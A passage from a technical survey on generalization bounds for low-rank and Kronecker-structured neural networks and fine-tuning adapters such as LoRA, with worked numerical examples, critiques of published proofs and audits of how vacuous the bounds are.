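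To reduce the exponential dependence on depth, Suzuki and colleagues replace $R^{L-1}$ by $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ measures how strongly the later layers amplify small disturbances on the training data. Arora and colleagues introduced similar quantities, and the measured values are usually much smaller than the product of spectral norms.

Suzuki and colleagues concede that standard Rademacher arguments can handle weight matrices with decaying singular values. Their method matters more when the activations, the outputs of each layer, lie close to a low-dimensional space. A narrower network can then imitate the original, but the proof establishes this only on the training inputs, so the population distance has to be bounded separately. If the singular values of the weights and the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance both decay very fast, the bound approaches

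$$L^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N}}+\frac{L\sum_\ell m_\ell}{N},$$

up to constants. In the ten-layer example these terms are 0.13 and 0.01. The width now appears only in the second term, which falls as $1/N$.

### The nearest sum of Kronecker products

For Kronecker structure, finding the nearby structured network is just as easy. By the same rearrangement as for the covers, the sum of $r$ two-factor products nearest to a weight matrix $W$ in Frobenius norm comes from keeping the $r$ largest singular values of the rearranged $W$. If the rearranged matrix has singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, the error is

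$$\|W-W_r\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i^2},$$

as Hogue, Kirby and Narayan (2023) state in *Weight Matrix Dimensionality Reduction in Deep Learning via Kronecker Multi-layer Architectures*.

Take the 4 by 4 diagonal matrix with entries 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 2 by 2 factors. After rearrangement, the only nonzero entries form the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

whose singular values are 5.465 and 0.366. Keeping the larger one gives the nearest Kronecker product,

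$$\begin{pmatrix}5.00&0\\0&2.21\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}0.817&0\\0&0.576\end{pmatrix},$$

which is diagonal with entries 4.09, 2.88, 1.81 and 1.27. The Frobenius error is 0.366, about 7% of the norm of $W$. The nearest rank-one matrix has an error of 3.74, or 68%, so this matrix is close to one structured class and far from the other. Two Kronecker products reproduce it exactly.

The error passes through a network almost as it does for low rank, with one difference. Dropping singular values of $W$ itself never increases its spectral norm, but dropping singular values of the rearranged matrix can. In the example the spectral norm rises from 4 to 4.09. Replacing the layers one at a time, starting from the output, gives an output error of at most

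$$B\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\prod_{j<\ell}\|W_j\|\Big)\,\|W_\ell-\bar W_\ell\|\,\Big(\prod_{j>\ell}\|\bar W_j\|\Big),$$

where $\bar W_j$ is the Kronecker approximation of layer $j$. Its norm is at most $\|W_j\|+\|W_j-\bar W_j\|$.

Consider three ReLU layers, each equal to the example matrix divided by 4, with inputs of length at most 1. Each layer has spectral norm 1, its approximation has norm 1.021, and the error per layer is 0.068 in spectral norm. The bound on the output error is

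$$0.068\,\big(1+1.021+1.021^2\big)\approx0.21.$$

Using the Frobenius error of each layer instead gives 0.28. The true largest error is smaller, at 0.065, because the worst direction for one layer is not the worst for the whole network. The bound holds at every input, so the direct transfer applies, and for a 1-Lipschitz loss the gap of the original network is at most the gap of the Kronecker network plus 0.42. The theorem of Suzuki and colleagues would reduce this added term if the trained network belongs to a class with a small cover, such as one where the singular values of the rearranged matrices decay quickly.

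It is doubtful that trained weights have this property. Hogue and colleagues approximated the weight matrices of small trained networks, including one for handwritten digits, by sums of Kronecker products. They needed nearly as many terms as the full separation rank to match the original test error. They concluded that truncating trained weights in this way was unattractive, and built an architecture with Kronecker factors and an extra nonlinear function between them.

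The theory of weight decay gives no reason to expect trained weights to lie close to a short sum of Kronecker products, because it concerns the singular values of $W$, not those of the rearranged matrix. Pushing $W$ towards low rank need not bring it closer to such a sum, since a generic rank-one matrix has the largest possible separation rank. If a network is trained with Kronecker factors from the start, its weights belong to the class exactly and the covering bounds apply directly.

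## Low-rank and Kronecker adapters in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a new task, usually with far fewer examples than pretraining used. Low-rank and Kronecker adapters train only a small set of new parameters. The change to the weights has low rank or Kronecker structure by construction, so there is no need to prove that training produces this structure.

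### The update around fixed pretrained weights

LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces a pretrained matrix $W_0$ of size $d_{\text{out}}\times d_{\text{in}}$ by

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. Training changes $A$ and $B$ and leaves $W_0$ alone. Usually $A$ starts with random entries and $B$ with zeros, so the first step begins exactly at the pretrained model. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and $r=8$, the two factors have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$.

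The sum $W$ normally has full rank, so a net for low-rank matrices does not cover it directly. But adding the same $W_0$ to two updates leaves the distance between them unchanged. Adding $W_0$ to every point of a net for the updates therefore gives a net for the weights, with the same number of points. For updates of Frobenius norm at most $\rho$, the earlier net with one orthonormal and one free factor gives an entropy of at most

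$$r\,(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})\ln\frac{6\rho}{\varepsilon}.$$

In a single linear layer, $W_0$ can have any norm without affecting this bound. In a deep network its norm does matter, because the other layers amplify an error in one layer. Take $L$ layers with ReLU functions, no additive constants and inputs of length at most 1, and let $s_\ell$ be the spectral norm of the pretrained matrix in layer $\ell$ plus $\rho$. If layer $\ell$ has $P_\ell$ trainable parameters, replacing one layer at a time gives an entropy of at most

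$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}P_\ell\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{6\rho L}{\varepsilon}\prod_{j\neq\ell}s_j\Big).$$

With 32 layers, $\rho=1$, every $s_\ell=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, each parameter contributes about 31 to the entropy, compared with 6.4 for a single layer. The pretrained weights make the bound about five times larger per parameter, but their 16.8 million entries per layer are not included in the parameter count.

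Like any reference matrix, $W_0$ must not depend on the fine-tuning examples, so the guarantee fails if the pretraining data contained them. Some LoRA variants start from a nonzero product $B_0A_0$ and subtract it from the frozen weights. When the product depends only on $W_0$, the class is another shift of the same set. LoRA-GA instead computes the starting point from gradients on the fine-tuning data, which raises a similar problem because the shift is unknown in advance. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* proves that the total update still has rank at most $2r$, so a net for rank $2r$ is enough, with about twice the entropy. Merging the update into the frozen weights and starting again requires a larger net, since $K$ rounds can reach every update of rank up to $Kr$.

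### Freezing one random factor

In *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters*, Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025) analyse a version of LoRA in which one factor keeps its random initial values. Earlier work had bounded the generalization gap averaged over random draws of that factor. The new bound holds with high probability for a single draw, which is what a person gets when fine-tuning a model.

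They consider a fully connected network with $T$ hidden layers and adapters in every layer. The entries of each frozen $B$ are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $\nu$, and the entries of each trainable $A$ lie between $-M$ and $M$. With $q$ trainable parameters in total, the proof runs as follows:

1. Fix the random factors. The network's outputs then depend only on the $q$ trainable numbers.
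2. A concentration bound for Gaussian matrices shows that, with high probability, no entry of any $BA$ exceeds some limit $R$.
3. Let $R_0$ be the largest pretrained parameter in absolute value. A theorem from approximation theory limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights. The resulting Lipschitz constant is at most $(2R+2R_0)^{cT}$, where $c$ depends on the input dimension, depth and width.
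4. A fine enough grid of values for the $q$ parameters therefore gives a net for the networks, with entropy at most $q\big(\Lambda+\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big)$, where $\Lambda=(cT+1)\ln(2R+2R_0)$.
5. Dudley's integral turns the entropy into a bound on the gap.

The result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{GAP}\le 4\min\Big\{1,\;6\sqrt{\frac{q\Lambda}{N}}\Big\}+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(2/\delta')}{N}},\qquad \delta'=1-\sqrt{1-\delta}.$$

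Since $q$ is proportional to $r$, the bound grows as $\sqrt{r/N}$ up to logarithms.

Step 2 contains a slip. The published proof bounds an entry of $BA$, $\sum_k B_{ik}A_{kj}$, by $M\,|\sum_k B_{ik}|$, which fails when the signs of $A_{kj}$ match those of $B_{ik}$. The correct bound, $M\sum_k|B_{ik}|$, grows as $r$, not $\sqrt r$. Step 3 also omits the factor by which $B$ magnifies a change in $A$. Both corrections affect only the logarithm, so the order $\sqrt{q/N}$ is unchanged.

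The constants in the bound are large. The trainable half of one rank-8 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has $q=32{,}768$, and the final step of the proof requires $\Lambda \ge 1.7$. Even with $\Lambda = 1.7$, the bound stays above 1 until there are about 32 million examples.

The argument is much simpler for a single layer. With $B$ fixed, the products $BA$ form a linear space of dimension at most $r\,d_{\text{in}}$, so the volume argument bounds the entropy by $r\,d_{\text{in}}\ln(3\rho/\varepsilon)$. This bound holds for every $B$ chosen independently of the data, whether random or not.

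Kratsios and colleagues recommend freezing one factor and doubling the rank instead of training both factors with the same number of parameters. They argue that training both makes the weights a quadratic function of the parameters, with a much larger Lipschitz constant. However, when the update has norm limits, the covering bound gives only weak support for this advice. For one layer with $\rho=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the entropy bound is 12% higher for training both factors than for freezing one, at an equal number of parameters.

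In their experiments with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the gap generally grew with the LoRA rank $r$ across several image classification tasks. It grew more slowly than $\sqrt r$, which is consistent with an upper bound but does not test how tight that bound is.

### The lower bound: $1/N$ or $1/\sqrt N$

The abstract of the same paper announces a matching lower bound of order $1/\sqrt N$, but the theorem shows only that the largest gap in the class exceeds $1/N$ with high probability. The proof explains the difference. It constructs a network that returns its input unchanged, feeds it fair coin flips labelled 0, and uses the absolute error as the loss. The gap of this network is the distance between the average of $N$ coin flips and 1/2. An anti-concentration inequality gives

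$$\Pr\Big[\text{gap}\le\frac{t}{2N}\Big]\le C\,\frac{t+1}{\sqrt N}$$

for a constant $C$. Kratsios and colleagues set $t=2$, which produces the threshold $1/N$. Taking $t$ to be a small multiple of $\sqrt N$ gives a gap of order $1/\sqrt N$ with constant probability.

The construction fails when $r$ is smaller than the width, because turning each layer into an identity map requires a frozen $B$ whose rank equals its number of rows. The conclusion does not need this construction. Setting every $A$ to zero leaves the pretrained network, which belongs to the class. If that network's loss varies from example to example, its generalization gap fluctuates by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$.

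So $1/\sqrt N$ is the right dependence on the number of examples. But this lower bound comes from the sampling noise of one fixed function. It does not contain $r$ or $q$, and does not show whether the factor $\sqrt q$ in the upper bound is necessary.

### Excess risk of order $rd/N$

Arunan J's *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* bounds the excess risk, for which faster rates are possible. The model has one adapted $d\times d$ matrix, and its prediction is $g\big((W_0+BA)x\big)$ for a fixed function $g$. The best update $\Delta^*$ has rank $r^*\le r$, and near it the excess risk of an update $\Delta$ lies between $\lambda_-\|\Delta-\Delta^*\|_F^2$ and $\lambda_+\|\Delta-\Delta^*\|_F^2$. The proof combines a low-rank cover with localisation. It bounds the excess risk of the network with the lowest training loss by

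$$K\,\frac{rd\,\ln N}{N}$$

plus a confidence term of order $\ln(1/\delta)/N$, leaving out the norm limit and $\lambda_-$ inside the logarithm.

The summary of results lists $K$ as an absolute constant, but the full theorem gives $K=2^{15}L^2\kappa^2$. Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and $\kappa=G^2b^2/\lambda_-$, where $G$ is the Lipschitz constant of $g$ and $b$ is the largest input length. $\kappa$ depends on the dimension $d$ because the inputs have a mean square of at most $b^2/d$ in some direction, so an update acting only on that direction barely changes the predictions. If the loss is half the squared error and the best predictor gives the mean label, then $\lambda_-\le G^2b^2/(2d)$, so $\kappa\ge 2d$ and $K\ge 2^{17}L^2d^2$. At $d=4096$ and $L=1$, $K$ is at least 2.2 trillion. In the linear model that Arunan J uses for the lower bound, older results give the order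 $rd/N$ without this factor, so the extra factor comes from the method of proof.

The lower bound uses Fano's inequality, which says that data carrying little information cannot identify one of many candidates:

1. Let each input be a $d\times d$ matrix $X$ of independent standard Gaussians. The label is the sum of the entrywise products of $X$ and $W_0+\Delta^*$, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Half the squared error then gives an excess risk of exactly $\tfrac12\|\hat\Delta-\Delta^*\|_F^2$ for an estimate $\hat\Delta$.
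2. Take a packing of $e^{c_0rd}$ matrices of rank at most $r$, each of norm $\eta/2$ and all at least $\eta/4$ apart.
3. The information that $N$ examples carry about which matrix is the true one is at most $N\eta^2/\sigma^2$.
4. With $\eta^2=c_0rd\sigma^2/(4N)$, any method picks the wrong matrix at least half the time. A wrong choice means an error of at least $\eta/8$, so the expected excess risk is at least $c_0rd\sigma^2/(1024N)$.

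The theorem states this bound for targets of rank $r^*$ and every allowed rank $r\ge r^*$. The bound cannot hold when $r$ is much larger than $r^*$, because the same paper shows that a nuclear-norm penalty followed by truncation to rank $r$ achieves an error of order $r^*d\sigma^2/N$ whatever the allowed rank. The contradiction comes from step 2, where the packing contains matrices of rank $r$, which are not permitted targets when $r>r^*$. The argument is valid at $r=r^*$, where it gives a lower bound of order $r^*d\sigma^2/N$.

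### Choosing the rank

Arunan J derives advice on the LoRA rank from these bounds. If $r<r^*$, the omitted singular values $\sigma_i$ of $\Delta^*$ add an error of $\tfrac12\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i^2$ however much data there is. If $r>r^*$, ordinary minimisation of the training loss is said to add an error of $rd/N$ because noise fills the unused directions, while the error of the nuclear-norm method still depends on $r^*$ instead of $r$. The best rank for ordinary training would then be $r^*$.

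At a finite sample size, the best rank can be lower. Each extra direction adds about $d/N$ to the error, so it is better to leave out any direction with $\sigma_i^2/2$ below that amount. The proof for large ranks also concerns a simpler estimator than the minimiser of the training loss. This estimator averages the inputs weighted by their labels and truncates the result to rank $r$.

A simulation with $d=64$, $r^*=4$ and 2,000 examples uses the same simple estimator. Its excess risk is 0.334 at rank 4 and 1.831 at rank 32, while the nuclear-norm method stays at 0.265 from rank 4 upwards. Since the target has norm 1, leaving the pretrained weights unchanged would give an excess risk of only 0.5, which the simple estimator already exceeds at rank 6.

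The paper's numerical example uses $d=4096$, $r=8$ and $N=10{,}000$, so the rate $rd/N$ is about 3.3, ignoring constants. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the excess risk cannot exceed 1, so the rate is uninformative at this sample size. Still ignoring constants, it drops below 1 only after 32,768 examples and reaches 0.1 at about 328,000.

Arunan J also fine-tuned two small language models 168 times across three settings, with eight ranks from 1 to 128 in each setting and seven random seeds for each rank. Every run used 500 training examples. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of a sentence and to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases.

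| Model and task | Best rank | Validation loss at best rank | Validation loss at rank 128 | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | 8 | 0.385 | 0.519 | 0.016 |
| DistilBERT, paraphrase | 32 | 0.574 | 0.637 | 0.264 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 32 | 0.271 | 0.642 | 0.016 |

With seven pairs of runs, 0.016 is the smallest $p$-value the two-sided test can give, so in both sentiment settings rank 128 did worse than the best rank for every seed. The comparison is slightly biased because the same runs were used to choose the best rank.

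The results support the predicted rate less well. In the first setting, the loss stays between 0.385 and 0.403 from rank 1 to rank 64, and nearly all the increase comes at rank 128. In the paraphrase task, the loss rises and falls with no clear pattern. These models have width 768, so $rd/N$ is already 1.5 at rank 1 and the theory is uninformative at every rank tested. All runs used the same learning rate and no weight decay, so RoBERTa's drop in accuracy from 90% to 65% at rank 128 could come from unstable training as well as from overfitting.

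### A cover for Kronecker adapters

Kronecker adapters replace the product $BA$ by Kronecker products. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Diving into Kronecker Adapters*, write the general form as

$$W=W_0+\sum_{i=1}^{r}B_i\otimes A_i,$$

where each $A_i$ is $r_1\times(d_{\text{in}}/r_2)$ and each $B_i$ is $(d_{\text{out}}/r_1)\times r_2$. The number of trainable parameters is

$$P=r\Big(\frac{r_1}{r_2}\,d_{\text{in}}+\frac{r_2}{r_1}\,d_{\text{out}}\Big),$$

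and the rank of the update can reach $r\,r_1r_2$, as long as the matrices are large enough. LoRA is the case $r_1=r_2=1$. At the other extreme, $r=1$ and $r_1=r_2=64$ give two 64 by 64 factors for a 4096 by 4096 update. They have 8,192 entries in total, an eighth of the number in rank-8 LoRA, and the update can have full rank.

As with LoRA, only the update needs a cover. The earlier rearrangement turns it into a matrix of rank at most $r$, and the net with one orthonormal and one free factor then applies. For updates of Frobenius norm at most $\rho$, the entropy is at most

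$$P\ln\frac{6\rho}{\varepsilon}.$$

The same formula holds for LoRA and for every choice of $r_1$ and $r_2$. It contains the number of trainable parameters but not the rank of the update.

The table compares adapters for one 4096 by 4096 linear layer with $\rho=1$, unit-norm inputs, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.01$. The last column is the single-net bound on the generalisation gap.

| Update | Trainable parameters | Largest rank | Entropy bound | Bound at 1 million examples |
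|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 16,777,216 | 4,096 | 95,700,000 | 6.9 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 | 8 | 419,000 | 0.48 |
| LoRA, rank 8, one factor frozen | 32,768 | 8 | 187,000 | 0.33 |
| Eight Kronecker products, $r_1=r_2=2$ | 65,536 | 32 | 419,000 | 0.48 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 1 | 52,400 | 0.18 |
| One product of 64 by 64 factors | 8,192 | 4,096 | 52,400 | 0.18 |

By the earlier argument with free rows, any net for the rank-8 LoRA class at this radius has an entropy of at least $32{,}768\ln 100\approx151{,}000$, so the advantage of the single Kronecker product does not come from a loose bound for LoRA. The Kronecker bound is still 1.6 at 10,000 examples and becomes informative only at about 27,000.

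### What each class can express

A smaller cover helps only if the adapter class contains a weight update that performs well on the task. As shown earlier, a generic rank-one matrix is not a Kronecker product, while the identity matrix is a Kronecker product with full rank, so neither the low-rank class nor the Kronecker class contains the other.

The choice between them therefore depends on what unrestricted updates look like. Taki and Fattah measured the difference between fully fine-tuned and pretrained weights. By an energy-based count, its rank was 118 on vision tasks and 340 on language tasks, far above the ranks of 8 or less that they consider for LoRA. The stable rank, which is the soft rank at $p=2$, was only 2 to 20, so a few directions dominate the updates, followed by a long tail of weak ones. On a set of skin images, Taki and Fattah's Kronecker adapters without input-dependent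 gates reached an effective rank of 95 to 362 with at most 46,000 parameters, while LoRA stayed below 30 even with a million. They add that effective rank alone does not determine accuracy.

Experiments by Bai and colleagues show the same thing more clearly. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters on 100,000 mathematics problems and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. With one Kronecker product and $r_1=r_2=2$, the update has rank at most 4, and the model scored 49.9%. Setting $r_1=r_2=64$ raises the possible rank to 4,096 with the same number of parameters, and the model scored 49.0%. With eight products, raising $r_1=r_2$ from 2 to 16 again left the number of parameters unchanged, and all scores were between 56.4% and 56.7%. Full fine-tuning reached 59.4%.

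In these comparisons, a higher possible rank did not improve performance, and the covering bound is the same for all of them. More parameters did not always help either. With $r_1=r_2=2$, increasing the number of products from one to four raised the score from 49.9% to 54.6%, but increasing it to 64 brought no further gain.

The shape of the factors can also matter. With $r=1$ and $r_1=2$, increasing $r_2$ from 2 to 16 raised the score from 49.9% to 53.9%, whereas increasing $r_1$ with $r_2=2$ did not help. Using a linear model where the $A_i$ start random and the $B_i$ start at zero, Bai and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to how well early training steps align with the gradient of full fine-tuning. For a square weight matrix, swapping $r_1$ and $r_2$ leaves $P$ unchanged, so the covering bound does not account for this effect.

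It also cannot capture most effects of initialisation. On five language-understanding tasks with the T5-Base model, the same paper reports an average of 82.1 for ordinary LoRA and 88.7 for LoRA-One, a variant with a different initialisation, although both train 3.24 million parameters. A Kronecker adapter with 0.41 million parameters averaged 87.3. These are test scores, not generalisation gaps, so they show which classes contain good updates that training can find but do not test the bounds.

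### Adapters with only two values per weight

For some adapters the union bound works without a net. Park and Lee (2026), in *BQ-LoRA*, train low-rank factors whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, multiplied by one learned scale per layer. There are exactly $2^{r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})}$ sign patterns, which gives an entropy of

$$r\,(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})\ln 2.$$

Only the scale still needs a covering net, and because it is a single number, it adds almost nothing to the entropy. For rank 8 and a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the entropy is about 45,400, roughly a ninth of the value for real-valued LoRA. In the table's setting, the bound at 1 million examples falls from 0.48 to 0.17.

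A finite class is even more useful in deep networks. If the scales also have finite precision, the union bound applies to whole networks at once, without limiting norms or tracking how errors grow from layer to layer. Ordinary adapters stored in 16 bits also form a finite class. Each parameter adds $16\ln2\approx11$ to the log of the class size, compared with 0.69 for sign adapters and 31 in the log covering number of the 32-layer network. For rank-16 sign adapters on all four attention matrices in each of LLaMA-2 7B's 32 layers, the log of the class size is still 11.6 million. The bound therefore exceeds 1 with fewer than about 5.8 million examples, and Park and Lee fine-tuned on 20,000.

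Park and Lee mention the finite-class bound from Massart's lemma but mainly develop a norm-based one. If every update has spectral norm at most $\tau$ and inputs have length at most $b$, the Rademacher complexity of one output coordinate is at most $\tau b/\sqrt N$. At the average scale they measured on LLaMA-2 7B, $\tau$ is about 70 for arbitrary signs and about 5 for signs that behave like random ones. The spectral norms of 960 trained sign matrices were within 5% of those of random matrices. With 20,000 examples, the smaller $\tau$ gives a complexity of about $0.035\,b$. An input with 4,096 entries of size 1 has $b=64$, so the bound is vacuous even for a single layer. They acknowledge that the values are not small at these dimensions and use the bound only for its scaling.

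The experiments with sign adapters partly support the idea that the smaller class generalises better. On Qwen2.5-7B, sign adapters had a higher final training loss than 16-bit adapters (1.18 against 1.02), but they averaged up to 66.7 on six benchmarks, compared with 63.7 for 16-bit adapters. On LLaMA-2 7B, sign adapters averaged 41.8 and 16-bit adapters 42.6. The benchmarks differ from the instruction data used for training, so neither comparison measures the generalisation gap that the bounds describe.

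## Checking a finished bound

The quickest way to check a finished bound is to plug in numbers for one concrete network and see whether the result is vacuous. A vacuous bound can still help compare classes of networks, but only if the comparison includes every factor that differs between the classes.

### An audit with numbers

Take a ReLU network with three 1000 by 1000 weight matrices and no biases. Each matrix has rank at most 10 and spectral norm at most 2, the inputs have length at most 1, and the loss is 1-Lipschitz. The training set has 60,000 examples, the same number as the MNIST training set of handwritten digits. The network has 3 million weights, or 50 per example.

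1. Replacing one layer by a net point changes the output by at most the error in that layer times the norms of the other two layers, which is a factor of 4. If every layer is accurate to $\eta$ in spectral norm, the output error is at most $12\eta$. A net of radius $\varepsilon$ for the network therefore needs $\eta=\varepsilon/12$.
2. Write each matrix as $UV^{\top}$, where $U$ has ten orthonormal columns and $V$ has spectral norm at most 2. Covering both factors in spectral norm gives an entropy of at most $20{,}000\ln(12/\eta)$ per layer.
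3. The three layers together have an entropy of at most $60{,}000\ln(144/\varepsilon)$, which is about 574,500 at $\varepsilon=0.01$.
4. With a failure probability of 0.01, the single-net bound on the generalisation gap is

$$0.02+\sqrt{\frac{574{,}500+5.3}{120{,}000}}\approx 2.21.$$

The best radius, about 0.064, lowers this only to 2.09, so the bound is vacuous. The table gives the bound at the best radius for larger samples. It also includes unrestricted layers and layers of width 1,024 that are Kronecker products of two 32 by 32 matrices, all with the same norm limits.

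| Examples | Rank 10 | Unrestricted | Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 2.09 | 12.1 | 0.71 |
| 288,000 | 1.00 | 5.9 | 0.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.55 | 3.3 | 0.19 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.19 | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| 36,400,000 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.03 |

The low-rank bound drops below 1 at about 288,000 examples, when the network still has ten times as many weights as examples. It doesn't drop below 0.1 until there are 36.4 million examples, or 12 per weight.

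A general theorem can give a far larger number for the same network. At $p=0$, the main term in the post hoc theorem of Ledent and colleagues is

$$960\,\sqrt{\ln\gamma}\;\ln N\,\sqrt{\frac{60{,}000}{N}},$$

where $\gamma$ is a polynomial in the dimensions, the norms and $N$. At 60,000 examples the four factors are 960, 5.8, 11.0 and 1, and their product is about 61,600. The term drops below 0.1 at roughly $6\times10^{17}$ examples. Part of the excess is avoidable. The factor $\ln N$ comes from a rough estimate of Dudley's integral, which converges without it, but removing it still leaves about 5,600.

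### Errors to look for

A common error is to choose the rank or norm after training without a union bound. This happens when a theorem fixes the rank in advance but the experiment uses the rank of the trained matrices. In the audit, correcting the error with a grid over the ranks and norms of all three layers, including the rounding, adds only about 650 to the entropy and 0.001 to the bound. The extra term in the theorem of Ledent and colleagues is much larger. Sakai and Imaizumi keep this term small in their simplified theorem by assuming that no nonzero weight matrix has an exponentially small spectral norm.

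Another error is to bound the norm of a product but not the norms of its factors when the proof covers the factors separately. In the audit, a bound on $UV^{\top}$ was enough because every such matrix has a factorisation in which $U$ has orthonormal columns. A bound on a three-factor Kronecker sum does not bound its separate terms, because large terms can cancel.

Following an error from the first net to the output, and writing down the norm at each step, can reveal a mismatch of norms. In a layer of width 1,000, accuracy $\eta$ in every coordinate allows a Euclidean error of $31.6\,\eta$. A proof that multiplies $\eta$ by spectral norms, which control Euclidean length, therefore understates the error by a factor of 31.6. In the audit, correcting this for two hidden layers would add only about 138,000 to the entropy and 0.25 to the bound, because the entropy depends on the logarithm of the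 radius. If the entropy has the form $K/\varepsilon^2$, the same correction multiplies it by 1,000.

Logarithms can hide a factor of depth. The 144 in the audit is $6\cdot3\cdot2^3$, and for $L$ layers it becomes $6L\,2^L$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, each parameter contributes 9.6 to the entropy with three layers and 30.6 with thirty, so the deeper network has ten times as many parameters but 32 times the entropy. An order-of-magnitude statement that drops the logarithm of the product of norms misses this growth. Ledent and colleagues absorb the logarithm of the largest norm but keep the factor of $L$ that comes from the product, because their count for full-rank networks then matches classical lower bounds on the VC dimension. Two papers with different conventions can therefore report different powers of depth for essentially the same result.

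Constants can also reverse a comparison. For the audited network, the leading term of the bound by Ledent and colleagues, $\sqrt{L\cdot60{,}000/N}$, is 1.7, while the single-net bound with all its constants is 2.1. But their complete theorem gives 61,600. Sakai and Imaizumi also compare only stand-ins for the leading factors, using trained BERT language models of several sizes. Their factors grow more slowly with depth and width than those of earlier norm-based bounds, but this does not show which complete bound is smaller.

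A bound that grows with rank does not prove that higher rank makes generalisation worse, because proving that requires a lower bound on the generalisation gap. In the table, the bound for Kronecker layers is about a third of the bound for rank-10 layers, even though the Kronecker layers can have rank 1,024.

### Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Ledent and colleagues evaluated their bounds and earlier ones on trained networks. For MNIST they used three nonlinear hidden layers of width 300, 400, 500 or 700. They encouraged low rank by placing four linear layers before each nonlinear one and choosing the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at 90% or more.

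Accuracy and the generalisation gap stayed constant as the networks widened, so a bound that tracked the gap would have too. The new bounds grew with width, but more slowly than the norm-based and parameter-counting bounds. Even at $p=0$ they improved on parameter counting, because some of the structure was exactly low rank. Measuring activation sizes on the training data instead of multiplying spectral norms often lowers the bounds further.

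The plots leave out constants and logarithms, which makes one rival low-rank bound look smaller than it is. That bound contains a factor $C_1^L$, which Ledent and colleagues plotted with $C_1=1$ and $C_1=2$, although they estimate that $C_1$ is at least 11. For three layers, that estimate would make the factor at least 1,331 instead of 1 or 8.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used networks with three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the image, followed by five fully connected layers of width 100 to 1,000. Every spectral norm was held at 1. The leading terms of the new bounds were again smaller than those of the other bounds. The best $p$ was often 0 for the convolutional layers and more moderate for the fully connected ones.

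They also fixed $p$ and divided each bound by its value at width 100. The parameter-counting bound grew in proportion to the width throughout. For moderate $p$, the new bounds grew up to width 300, stayed roughly level up to 700 and rose less regularly from 800. The test error was also roughly level in the middle range.

These experiments support the claim that the bounds tighten when the weights have low rank. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the linear layers, strong weight decay and fixed spectral norms all favour the new bounds, and the CIFAR-10 results use one trained network per width. They also do not show that any of the bounds is below 1.

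### Counting codes

Much smaller numbers are possible if one counts codes instead of covering a set. A code assigns a string of bits to every model it can describe, for example the contents of a compressed file. The code must be fixed before anyone sees the data. The union bound then gives a model with a code of $C$ bits a share of the failure probability of about $2^{-C}$. If the loss has range $\Delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model satisfies

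$$\text{expected loss}\le\text{training loss}+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

*Bound to Disagree* traces this use of code length for neural networks to work by Zhou and colleagues in 2019.

A code reproduces the network exactly, so the bound does not require norm limits or tracking of errors between layers, as with finite-precision adapters. Each model also has its own code length, so a post hoc guarantee does not require a separate grid over ranks and norms.

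The two methods are closely related because the list of points in a net is also a code. In the audit, an entropy of 574,500 corresponds to 829,000 bits, or 13.8 bits for each of the 60,000 factor entries. Storing each entry in 2 bits would reduce the complexity term to 0.83 at 60,000 examples. This helps only if the network still fits the training data at that precision.

As with other compression bounds, the guarantee may not hold for the original model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) raises this objection. A covering-number bound avoids the problem because it covers every real-valued network in the class.

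### Non-vacuous bounds for language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained the first bounds of this kind by treating each training document as one example. There are relatively few documents, so the models had to be extremely small when compressed. The method, SubLoRA, restricts the LoRA factors to a random low-dimensional subspace, so encoding them takes only a random seed and the coordinates in that subspace. However, the models with the best bounds wrote ungrammatical text.

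*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts each token as an example, where tokens are the words and word pieces that a model predicts one at a time. This gives 9 billion examples from OpenWebText. Tokens in a document are not independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. The paper instead uses Azuma's inequality, which allows each token to depend on the ones before it.

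The loss is the number of bits needed to encode the next token, and it has no upper limit. Mixing each prediction with a small share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens limits the range of the loss to $\log_2(1+(1-\alpha)V/\alpha)$, or about 19 bits for $\alpha=0.1$ and $V=50{,}000$. A small extra output of the network sets $\alpha$ separately for each token, which lowers the bound.

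They trained GPT2 models with 124 million parameters in several structured forms, rounded the weights and measured the code length. One of these forms, the Monarch matrix, is a product of two block-diagonal matrices with the coordinates reordered in between. For other models, they only rounded the weights after ordinary training. The table gives upper bounds on the expected loss and on the error rate of the model's top choice for the next token.

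| Model and form | Bits per token | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2, 124 million, SubLoRA | 10.49 | 90.4% |
| GPT2, 124 million, LoRA | 7.85 | 78.2% |
| GPT2, 124 million, Kronecker | 8.03 | 80.8% |
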